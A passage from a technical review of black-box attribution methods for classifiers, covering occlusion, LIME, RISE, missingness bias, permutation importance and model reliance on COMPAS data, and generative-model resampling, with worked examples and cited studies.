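Larger squares can also find effects that smaller ones miss. If either eye is enough for the label "dog", a square that hides one eye changes nothing, as in the OR classifier. If the two eyes span 56 pixels, a 64-pixel square can hide both and lower the probability. The tester then knows that the region matters, but not that it contains two interchangeable parts.

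The result also depends on the fill colour, which serves as the reference value. Painting a black nose black changes almost nothing, so the nose would seem unimportant, whereas painting it white adds a bright shape to the middle of the face. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that avoids choosing a single colour by filling the patch with random pixel values. However, squares of coloured noise are rare in photographs. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, warn that results from such tests apply only to the exact pixels changed and the exact change made to them.

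### LIME fits a line to many partly hidden images

A tester who suspects redundant evidence can hide several regions at once, but there are too many combinations to try them all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that tries a random sample of them. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels and runs the classifier on each altered photograph. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output based on whether each superpixel is visible. Each superpixel's coefficient in this model is its attribution.

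The fit gives more weight to altered photographs closer to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two images and σ is a width chosen by the tester. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of superpixels before it calculates the final coefficients. For text, it removes words instead of superpixels.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not been trained on. LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The tester can check this kind of finding against the data, so it is useful even if the exact coefficients are unreliable.

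A linear model can't describe every classifier, even close to one input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well it fits the sampled outputs and reporting this with the explanation. They also mention a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Greying out superpixels would not reveal this rule, because the colour tone belongs to the whole image. Sampling also adds error, since two runs with different random samples can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from fitting the linear model.

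### RISE averages over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without the linear model. They multiply the photograph by many random masks, which darken some parts and leave others visible, and define the importance of a pixel as the classifier's mean output over the masks in which that pixel is visible. With N masks, the estimate for pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ Mⱼ) Mⱼ(λ) / (N × E[M])

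where I is the photograph, Mⱼ(λ) is the brightness that mask j leaves at the pixel, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average brightness of a mask.

To make each RISE mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarge it with smooth edges and shift it by a random distance. They do this because switching every pixel on or off independently would allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and tiny scattered changes might disturb the classifier in odd ways. In one photograph of sheep, the classifier also gave some probability to "cow", which RISE attributed to the only black sheep. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, still presents RISE as a method for any vision model whose internals are inaccessible.

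A photograph with two dogs shows how these methods deal with redundancy. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. The photograph has three regions (left dog, right dog and grass), and each is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. For LIME, we give all masks equal weight and include a constant in the linear model.

| Region | Occlusion | LIME | RISE | RISE minus mean output |
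|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Right dog | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Occlusion gives each dog a score of zero, while LIME and RISE rank both dogs above the grass. RISE still gives the grass 0.75, because at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the masks whether or not the grass is. A RISE score therefore means little until one compares it with the scores of other regions or subtracts the mean.

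LIME's advantage over occlusion depends on σ. If σ is so small that only photographs with one hidden region have much weight, all the outputs in the fit are 1 and LIME returns the same zeros as occlusion. Because it averages, LIME also shares a drawback with Shapley values: it can't distinguish a classifier that needs only one of the dogs from one that needs both, since the coefficients are 0.5 in either case.

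Random masks also become less effective as redundancy grows. With ten dogs in the photograph, hiding one changes the classifier's output only when the other nine are hidden too. If each dog is visible half the time, its LIME coefficient is 1/512, and only one mask in 1,024 hides all ten. Leaving each dog visible only 10% of the time would raise the coefficient to 0.39, but most of the photograph would then be grey or black, making it less like the training data.

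### When the classifier responds to the cover

Covering part of a photograph can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how common such errors are. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the way a tester represents missing parts.

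Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. The transformer cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Because its later layers accept any number of tokens, they could delete the tokens of the unwanted patches. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangular image, so for ResNet-50 they painted the patches black instead.

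The tests used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look like a pattern of black squares. Its label often changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, the model's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original one. The vision transformer usually kept its label or moved to a related one, in one example from flatworm to sea slug.

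This bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The overlap was hardly better than between random rankings. In a second check, they removed the patches that LIME had ranked highest for ResNet-50, and then those ranked highest at random. The label changed about equally fast in both cases. For the vision transformer, LIME's ranking clearly beat the random one. (Its rankings also agreed perfectly across colours, but this was inevitable, since deleting a token involves no colour.)

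Filling the patches with the data set's average colour, a random colour for each photograph or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was weaker for very large patches, which suggests that scattered small patches cause more bias than one large one. The results are therefore stronger evidence against LIME and RISE than against covering part of a photograph with a single grey square.

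Deleting tokens requires changing the computation inside the network, so a tester with only an API cannot do it. Using a vision transformer still helps without token deletion, because black patches harmed its performance much less than they harmed ResNet-50's, though more than deleting tokens did. But the developer chooses the architecture, and an outside tester may not know which one it is. Unusual masks can also mislead vision transformers. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) got one to predict a chosen class from an all-black image by optimising the mask.

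The tester can at least look for signs of the bias by recording the new label as well as the fall in probability. "Tennis ball" was a reasonable answer for the photograph of the Pomeranian, because there was a ball in it. If covering parts of a flatworm photograph produces "crossword puzzle", the classifier is probably responding to the cover. The tester can also hide random regions of the same total size. If this lowers the probability as much as hiding the supposedly important regions, the map is weak evidence of which parts of the photograph matter to the classifier.

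### Deleting words until nothing is left to understand

Words seem easier to remove than pixels because deleting a word leaves no gap to fill. The usual test deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) extended this test by repeatedly deleting the least important word and recalculating the importance scores for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They expected the remaining words to be the important ones.

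One of their models took as input a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answered that he spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such results were common in all three tasks that Feng and colleagues tried. The reduced text averaged 2.3 words for questions about a paragraph or a picture, and 1.5 for sentences that the model had to compare with another sentence. Crowd workers struggled to understand these fragments. On the paragraph questions, their score (which measures overlap with the correct answer) fell from 81 to 32, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. When the workers had to choose between a reduced text and one with words deleted at random, they chose each about half the time.

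Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had rewarded the models for confident answers to complete questions and had never shown them fragments that deserved an uncertain answer. But a low score in the deletion test can still be correct. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos", although the paragraph also named the other team's practice ground. The low score correctly exposed a fault in the model, which would have given the same answer with the team's name removed from the question.

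The instability of the scores is harder to defend. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the deletion of one seemingly unimportant word. A list of word scores therefore cannot predict the effect of several deletions.

These models came before the transformer-based language models that are now standard, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Anyone who can submit text to a model can still run the test. Feng and colleagues used gradients to quickly find the next word to delete, but report that trying every deletion selected the same words. Trying every deletion takes at most 55 queries for a ten-word question.

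### Training the classifier on masked inputs

If covered inputs cause problems because they were absent from the training data, the classifier's developer can add them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tested this on text classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer language model.

Their argument for this differs from that of earlier critics, who had said that when an output falls after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input caused it. Hase and colleagues reply that for a particular trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the output. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to use words as evidence. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on single words labelled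 positive or negative, and a tester replaces each word with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurs in those data. Every test then compares the output for the real word with the output for the same placeholder. No training example determined the placeholder's output, so it depends largely on accidents such as the model's random initial weights.

The effect also depends on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell with each of five methods. For ordinary models, the best two methods were replacing the words with the mask token and making the network's attention layers ignore them. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method, and replacing their internal representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. A tester who can submit only text can delete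 words, or type a mask token if the interface accepts it, but cannot use the methods that change the network's internal values.

As a remedy, they added to each training batch a copy of every text with its original label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Jain and colleagues found a similar improvement in ResNet-50 after retraining it on images with half the patches blacked out.

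A developer may find a loss of 0.7 points acceptable. An outside tester can't retrain the classifier, and Jain and colleagues point out that results for a retrained substitute may not hold for the original. Suppose a developer took the duplicated-input classifier, which used only x₁, and retrained it with entries missing at random. The new version would learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ was hidden. Hiding either entry alone would then change nothing, so the occlusion score for x₁ would fall from 1 to 0, while the score for x₂ would stay at 0.

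It is also unclear what a classifier should learn to do with a masked input. Hase and colleagues train it to give the original label, so it learns to guess from the remaining words. Feng and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers further on the nonsensical fragments to make them uncertain about such inputs. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, and the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The two training goals would give different outputs for the same fragment, and therefore different attributions. A tester who can ask the developer for a classifier trained on masked inputs should also ask which goal the training used.

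Even with a well-prepared classifier, the tester must choose which words to hide. Hase and colleagues let several methods run the model the same number of times, typically 1,000, to find a few words that would preserve the prediction on their own. In nine of ten comparisons, trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME. For this task, an auditor with a limited number of queries would do better to search directly than to fit a linear model, as LIME does.

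### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Occlusion, LIME and RISE all record how much the output changes, but a large change can have several causes. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) proposes to separate these causes by following the change in stages. The tester takes an image and a copy with one factor altered, such as the background. The tester then reveals both versions step by step, starting from the same uninformative picture, such as a heavy blur. At each step, the tester subtracts the classifier's output for the altered version from its output for the original.

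The difference between the two finished images, d, determines how to classify the earlier differences. If d is larger than a small threshold, differences with the same sign as d count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If d is below the threshold, all the differences count as fragility, because the classifier reacted earlier to something that hardly matters in the finished images. The three amounts always add up to the average size of the differences.

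Suppose the differences at three steps are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The last difference is d, which is positive, so evidence is (0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.233 and contradiction is 0.1/3 = 0.033. For a second pair with differences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, fragility is 0.8/3 = 0.267. The average size of the differences is 0.267 for both pairs, although only the first pair has an effect on the finished image.

The method was tested on 72 image classifiers, including vision transformers, with photographs that differed only in their background. For 8,289 comparisons, cases were chosen that had almost equal average differences but behaved differently in separate tests. The largest of the three amounts matched a behaviour that was actually present in 96.4% of these comparisons, while the average difference alone did so in 35.0%. The same pairs of images were also revealed in two ways, by gradually removing a blur and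 by uncovering one patch at a time. Compared with removing the blur, uncovering patches raised the average difference by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but hardly changed evidence. Much of what a patch-based test measures may therefore come from the patches and not from the factor under study.

The simplest measurement, d, still did well on its own at the task it matched, which was detecting whether a new background would disrupt a prediction. It scored 0.96, slightly better than evidence at 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra steps helped with images where d was close to zero but other disturbances of the background could still change the prediction. On those images, fragility scored 0.88 and d only 0.32.

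DECAF needs only the classifier's outputs, and testing one factor in nine steps takes 18 queries. You's comparison lists 49 queries for occlusion and 256 for RISE, but those cover a map of the whole photograph, and DECAF would need a separate altered version for every region of such a map. The categories also depend on the chosen pair, the threshold and how the images are revealed, and You does not claim that fragility identifies a cause. More importantly for occlusion, d is a comparison with an altered image. If the altered version contains a black square and the classifier responds to the square, DECAF will count that response as evidence.

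## Marginal resampling: shuffling one column of a recidivism data set

A tester who removes a value from a table can replace it with a real value from the same column in another row, an option that a photograph doesn't offer. To find out how much a classifier relies on defendants' prior convictions, the tester can shuffle that column so that each defendant gets someone else's number. Courts in the United States increasingly use models that predict recidivism (committing another crime), and some of these models are proprietary. Researchers have used a version of the shuffling test to study one of the proprietary models, COMPAS.

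### Breiman's permutation importance

Leo Breiman proposed the test in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The version for any classifier has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every record and calculate its loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, such as the share of wrong labels.
2. Shuffle one column at random, leaving the other columns and the true outcomes in place.
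3. Run the classifier on the altered records and calculate the loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the column's permutation importance.

Shuffling keeps the column's values and their proportions, but the values no longer carry information about the outcome. Breiman shuffled the inputs of each tree separately and measured the loss on records left out of that tree's training data. A black-box tester cannot access the individual trees, so she shuffles the inputs of the whole model.

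### Model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them:

model reliance = loss after switching the column / original loss

Another version of the test replaces the single random shuffle with every possible switch, giving each person every other person's value in turn. Suppose a classifier predicts rearrest for anyone with a prior conviction, and the data contain four defendants.

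| Defendant | Prior conviction | Rearrested | Original prediction | Wrong after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Right | 2 of 3 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Right | 2 of 3 |
| C | No | No | Right | 2 of 3 |
| D | No | Yes | Wrong | 1 of 3 |

The original loss is 1/4 = 0.25. After switching, 7 of 12 predictions are wrong, a loss of 0.583, so the model reliance is 0.583/0.25 = 2.33. A model reliance of 1 means that switching the column's values does not change the loss, and 2 means that the loss doubles.

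The ratio can make a small change look large when the classifier is very accurate. An increase in the error rate from 1% to 3% gives a reliance of 3, while an increase from 20% to 30% gives only 1.5. An auditor should therefore report the two losses along with the ratio.

Testing each record with every other record's value in the column takes n(n − 1) queries for n records, or about 11.4 million for 3,373 defendants. Fisher and colleagues also give an estimate that takes only about one query per defendant, by splitting the data into halves and exchanging the column's values between them.

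### When loss and output disagree

Shuffling a column can change many predictions without changing the average loss. Suppose a risk score adds 20 points for anyone whose hearing falls on a Monday, and the day has nothing to do with reoffending or with the other columns. Shuffling the day changes many individual scores but leaves the average loss the same. The model reliance is therefore exactly 1, even though a defendant with 20 extra points has good reason to object.

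For a linear model with squared error, a formula in Fisher and colleagues gives the exact condition for this. With two columns, it is equivalent to

model reliance = 1 + 2β₁ Cov(X₁, Y − β₂X₂) / original loss

where Y is the outcome, β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Raising X₁ by one unit always changes the output by β₁. The loss responds only if X₁ is related to Y − β₂X₂, the part of the outcome that the other column leaves unexplained. Reliance can even fall below 1 if the model uses a column in the wrong direction, because scrambling the column then makes the predictions more accurate.

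Conversely, if a switch lowers a probability from 0.51 to 0.49, a test on outputs measures a change of only 0.02, but a loss that counts wrong labels may increase by one error.

A test based on loss has a further problem with recidivism data, because courts and police record arrests and convictions rather than crimes. A column that predicts where police make arrests can therefore score highly even if it is a poor predictor of who commits crimes. A test based on the classifier's outputs avoids this problem because it needs no outcome data. It is better suited to a defendant's complaint, while a test based on loss suits an agency deciding which columns are worth collecting.

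### A range over all well-performing models

As the duplicated-input case showed, equally accurate models can rely on different columns. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, that both are 0 for half the defendants and 1 for the rest, and that the outcome matches them 90% of the time. Four simple classifiers make identical predictions for every real defendant but differ in their reliance on x₁.

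| Classifier | Original loss | Loss after switching x₁ | Reliance on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| x₂ only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

Fisher and colleagues therefore consider all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. This set is called a "Rashomon set", after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. They report the lowest and highest reliance within the set, a range they call model class reliance. In the example, it runs from 1 to 5, even with ε set to zero.

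If the top of the range is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the column, while a high bottom means that every accurate model has to use it. The range can be hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues give workable procedures for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

An auditor who can query a classifier can measure that classifier's own reliance, so the auditor does not need a range. The range is more useful when nobody outside the company can submit inputs.

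### Race and sex in the COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues had less than black-box access to COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed. They had a public data set of defendants from Broward County, Florida, with their recorded COMPAS scores, but they couldn't submit altered records to be scored. Instead, they trained their own models to predict the COMPAS score for violent recidivism and studied how much the accurate ones relied on each group of columns.

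The data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The "inadmissible" group of columns contained race and sex, and the "admissible" group contained age, the number of priors and whether the current charge was a felony. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics worried that it used proxies, which are other facts statistically related to race. In the substitute models, the race column can stand in for proxies that COMPAS uses but the data set lacks.

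Fisher and colleagues concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. This does not show that the score ignores them. The conclusion assumes that at least one accurate substitute model relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS.

Their simulations show how such an assumption can fail. They fitted linear models to relationships with increasing curvature and calculated intervals meant to contain the true reliance at least 95% of the time. The intervals met that target up to moderate curvature but missed it beyond that, even though they were typically two to four times as wide as those from a standard method. The models for COMPAS were more flexible than these linear ones, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

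The number of priors is a more serious problem because, as Fisher and colleagues note, unequal arrest rates can bias this column too. If COMPAS relies heavily on priors, and priors partly reflect how the police treat different groups, the analysis counts that influence as admissible. So the result cannot settle whether the score treats the groups fairly.

### Shuffled records that could not exist

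Shuffling a column breaks its relationship with the other columns as well as with the outcome. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with columns for gender and pregnancy. After pregnancy is shuffled, the score depends on the model's output for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Rows for pregnant men are off-distribution, so the model has to extrapolate its learned rule to a region without data.

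Some shuffled records are arithmetically inconsistent. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) discusses telescope data in which one column is the logarithm of size divided by the product of width and length. If the tester shuffles only that column, its values no longer match the three columns that define it.

To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with a known answer. The outcome was a number rather than a class, but the argument applies to both:

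y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every column was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a larger coefficient should mean a higher importance. All columns were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 50 data sets of 2,000 records, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on each, and ranked the columns by permutation importance.

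With no correlation, all three kinds of model gave the right order. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models still gave the right order. Their expected permutation importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the column's variance, so correlation does not enter the formula. They also extrapolated correctly, because the true relationship was linear.

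In a second experiment, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of only 0.8, and data sets ranged from 100 to 5,000 records. In small samples, correlation made the two columns seem more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger samples removed the effect when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler simulation shows how a forest can assign importance to an irrelevant column. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect, and the correlation parameter was again 0.9. Suppose shuffling produces a record with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. A tree that splits on x₁ groups it with training records whose outcomes are near 0.1. A tree that splits on x₂ groups it with training records where x₂ is high. Those records also have high x₁, so the tree predicts something near 0.9. The forest averages its trees' predictions, so its output changes with x₂. With neural networks, the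 predictions of networks trained on separate samples from the same process instead diverged more the farther the inputs were from the data, and these fluctuations raised the importance scores.

Extrapolation only partly explains the high scores of correlated columns. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated columns with real effects produce a strong joint signal, so the forest splits on them more often. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had likewise identified two causes: correlated columns are more likely to be chosen when the trees are built, and shuffling raises their scores further. Changing the shuffling method can correct only the second cause.

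Shuffling can also understate a column's importance. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* points out that this can happen when different combinations of columns support the same prediction, as Efron showed with gene-activity data from a prostate cancer study.

### Retraining, conditional draws and strata

Hooker and Mentch compare four alternatives. Three train a new model after dropping the column, shuffling it, or resampling it conditionally. The fourth also resamples conditionally but keeps the original model, so it is the only one a black-box tester can use. In simulations with 10 data sets of 200 records, all four ranked the columns in the same order, apart from random variation, and gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when they were correlated.

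For a linear model, a column's conditional score is proportional to the variance that remains in it once the other columns are known. If two normally distributed columns have a correlation of 0.9, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of each column's variance remains once the other is known. Its conditional score is therefore about a fifth of its marginal score, even though the model's coefficient is the same.

Hooker and Mentch also tested a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature ranked high on Breiman's measure but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They warn that choosing columns by Breiman's measure might have favoured temperature over the year column and harmed later analysis. This warning matters to someone building a new model, but a retrained forest cannot show how much the original relied on temperature.

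The simplest way to approximate conditional draws is to shuffle within strata, which are groups of similar records. For example, a tester can shuffle priors only within age bands, so that a 19-year-old never receives a 60-year-old's priors. Strobl and colleagues introduced this kind of shuffling for random forests. Fisher and colleagues define a version for any model, conditional model reliance, which switches values only between people who match on all the other columns.

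Exact matches are rare when the columns take many values, so Fisher and colleagues suggest swapping only the part of a value that the other columns don't predict. Suppose a regression predicts one prior for a 20-year-old and four for a 50-year-old. The younger defendant has two, one more than predicted, and the older has four, as predicted. Swapping the differences between actual and predicted counts gives the younger defendant one prior and the older five. This assumes that the differences have the same distribution at every age, which may not hold if older defendants' records vary more.

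Strata also become impractical when there are many columns. Cutting five columns into four bands each gives 4⁵ = 1,024 strata, or about three defendants per stratum in the Broward County data. Ten columns would give more than a million strata. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that wide bands solve the shortage of records but can bring back substantial extrapolation. It also warns that shuffling within strata can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated columns.

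This understatement is most extreme for the four classifiers with duplicated columns. All four have a conditional reliance of 1, even the one that uses only x₁, because x₂ determines x₁.

In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) treat the choice between marginal and conditional importance as a matter of degree. Their method for random forests has a threshold that moves the score towards one or the other. A user should report the threshold, because the score measures something different at each setting.

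### Whether extrapolation is a fault

Some researchers defend the marginal score. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on random forests, calls a high score for a column with no effect of its own "not outright wrong", because several concepts of importance are legitimate. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, conclude that whether the higher scores count as bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, correlated markers may help locate the variant that matters.

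Marginal resampling is easier to defend when the question concerns only the model. In the simulation with an irrelevant x₂, the forest's output did change with x₂, so the score correctly described what the forest does with the altered records, even though it was wrong about how the data arose. Some real errors also resemble shuffling. If a clerk copies the number of priors from the wrong file, the new value is unrelated to the defendant's age, and a marginal test estimates how much damage such mistakes would do.

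The defence is weaker if the tester wants to know what the model relies on when it classifies real people. A test that uses unnatural inputs can mislead, because the model may behave differently on them than on real ones. A conditional test avoids most of these inputs, but it can miss a column that the model uses.

Recent work mostly treats the marginal score as faulty. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation errors. Cynthia Rudin, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the paper on model reliance. The team proposes three replacements, including a form of conditional model reliance, and reports that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

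*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that permutation importance violates one of its four reliability axioms when columns are correlated or redundant. In the proof, a model depends on two correlated columns, and the importance of each need not fall towards zero as their correlation approaches 1. Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing which columns to collect can do without a near-duplicate, but someone auditing an existing model would want to know that it uses both.

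*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores inflated by extrapolation, so that a user can switch to conditional shuffling where necessary. In simulated data, two correlated columns had much higher marginal scores than conditional scores, while the independent columns had similar scores on both. But such a gap can also appear without any extrapolation error, as it does in Hooker and Mentch's linear models, because the conditional score counts only the information that the other columns lack. A tester who finds a gap can also check how many of the shuffled records resemble any real record.

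## Conditional resampling: redrawing image patches and words with a generative model

In a table, a tester can avoid many impossible records by shuffling a column only among similar people. This doesn't work for photographs, because hardly any two have the same pixels around a given patch. The tester can instead use a generative model, which has learned what images or sentences usually look like and can generate content that fits the surroundings. The tester hides a patch or a word, has the model fill the gap several times, and runs the classifier on each result.

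### Redrawing a patch from its surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used this idea to map which parts of a photograph count for or against a class. Their method, Prediction Difference Analysis, extends one that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had published in 2008. It has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and record p, the probability of the class of interest.
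2. Choose a patch of k by k pixels and a larger patch of l by l pixels around it.
3. Redraw the inner patch S times from a model of what it might contain, given the ring of pixels around it.
4. Run the classifier on each altered photograph and average the probabilities to get p̄.
5. Score the patch as log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(p̄/(1 − p̄)).

The tester repeats steps 2 to 5 for every position of the patch and gives each pixel the average score of the patches that covered it. If p is 0.9 and p̄ is 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, and the score is log₂(6) = 2.58. A negative score means the patch counts against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the label, while parts of its body counted against it. The classifier probably treated those parts as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

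A probability of 1 would make the odds infinite, so Zintgraf and colleagues replace p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992.

They model the hidden patch with a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many variables. They assume that a pixel depends mainly on its near neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the image. The colour of each hidden pixel is then a weighted sum of the surrounding colours plus some random variation. This method can fill in smooth areas such as sky, but it cannot produce a detailed structure such as an eye.

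With the standard settings of k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10, analysing one photograph took 20, 30 or 70 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on which of three networks was tested. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 215² = 46,225 patch positions, so with 10 samples at each, the method needs about 462,000 queries, more than most testers who pay by the query could afford.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried marginal draws, which took the patch at the same location from other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, the marginal map gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. With conditional draws, a pixel scores highly only if the classifier uses it and it can't be predicted from its neighbours, and the second condition doesn't depend on the classifier.

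Later researchers often call this approach PredDiff. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) relates it to conditional Shapley values because both average over the conditional distribution.

### Filling regions with a generative network

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the normal distribution with a generative adversarial network. One network learns to fill in missing parts of images, while a second learns to tell the results from real images. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being hidden, samples many masks from these probabilities, fills in the hidden parts and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's response.

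FIDO can search for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, or for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when the network fills in everything else. Chang and colleagues mostly used the second search because the first produced more artefacts. With 1,000 classes, a replacement can destroy a prediction by making any of the other 999 classes more likely, and small meaningless changes are often enough.

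FIDO took about one minute per photograph, but it isn't a black-box test because it adjusts its masks using the classifier's derivatives. The filling step doesn't need those derivatives. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adds a filling network to LIME and to sliding-patch occlusion. The new version of LIME was more robust than the original on scenes, close-ups and photographs of tiny objects, the kinds of image the filling network handles well.

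Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after a generative fill than after a fill of average colour, blur or noise. The attribution maps made with these fills gave mixed results on 50,000 photographs. On one measure, a map gets a lower, better score if it highlights a small region that the classifier still recognises after cropping and enlarging. Maps made with the adversarial network's fill scored −0.021, against 0.836 for the average colour. But when Chang and colleagues drew a box around each highlighted region and compared it with a human-drawn box around the object, the boxes were wrong 57.0% of the time with the network's fill, compared with 46.7% when the fill was the average of nearby pixels.

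Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier does not have to use the whole object. In one photograph of a fish, the map highlighted part of the net around it, which may well be what the classifier used. How closely a map matches human-drawn boxes is therefore weak evidence for or against its faithfulness.

### Replacing words with a language model

For text, the language model BERT was already a suitable generator. It was trained to predict hidden words, so it can give a probability for every word that might fill a gap. Two teams used it for attribution in 2020.

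Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered the probability to 0.890, which would give the comma a score of 2.5 on Zintgraf and colleagues' scale. Replacing it with "a" gives a probability of 0.977 and a score of only 0.13. Replacing it with "not" gives a probability of 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average output by only about 0.001.

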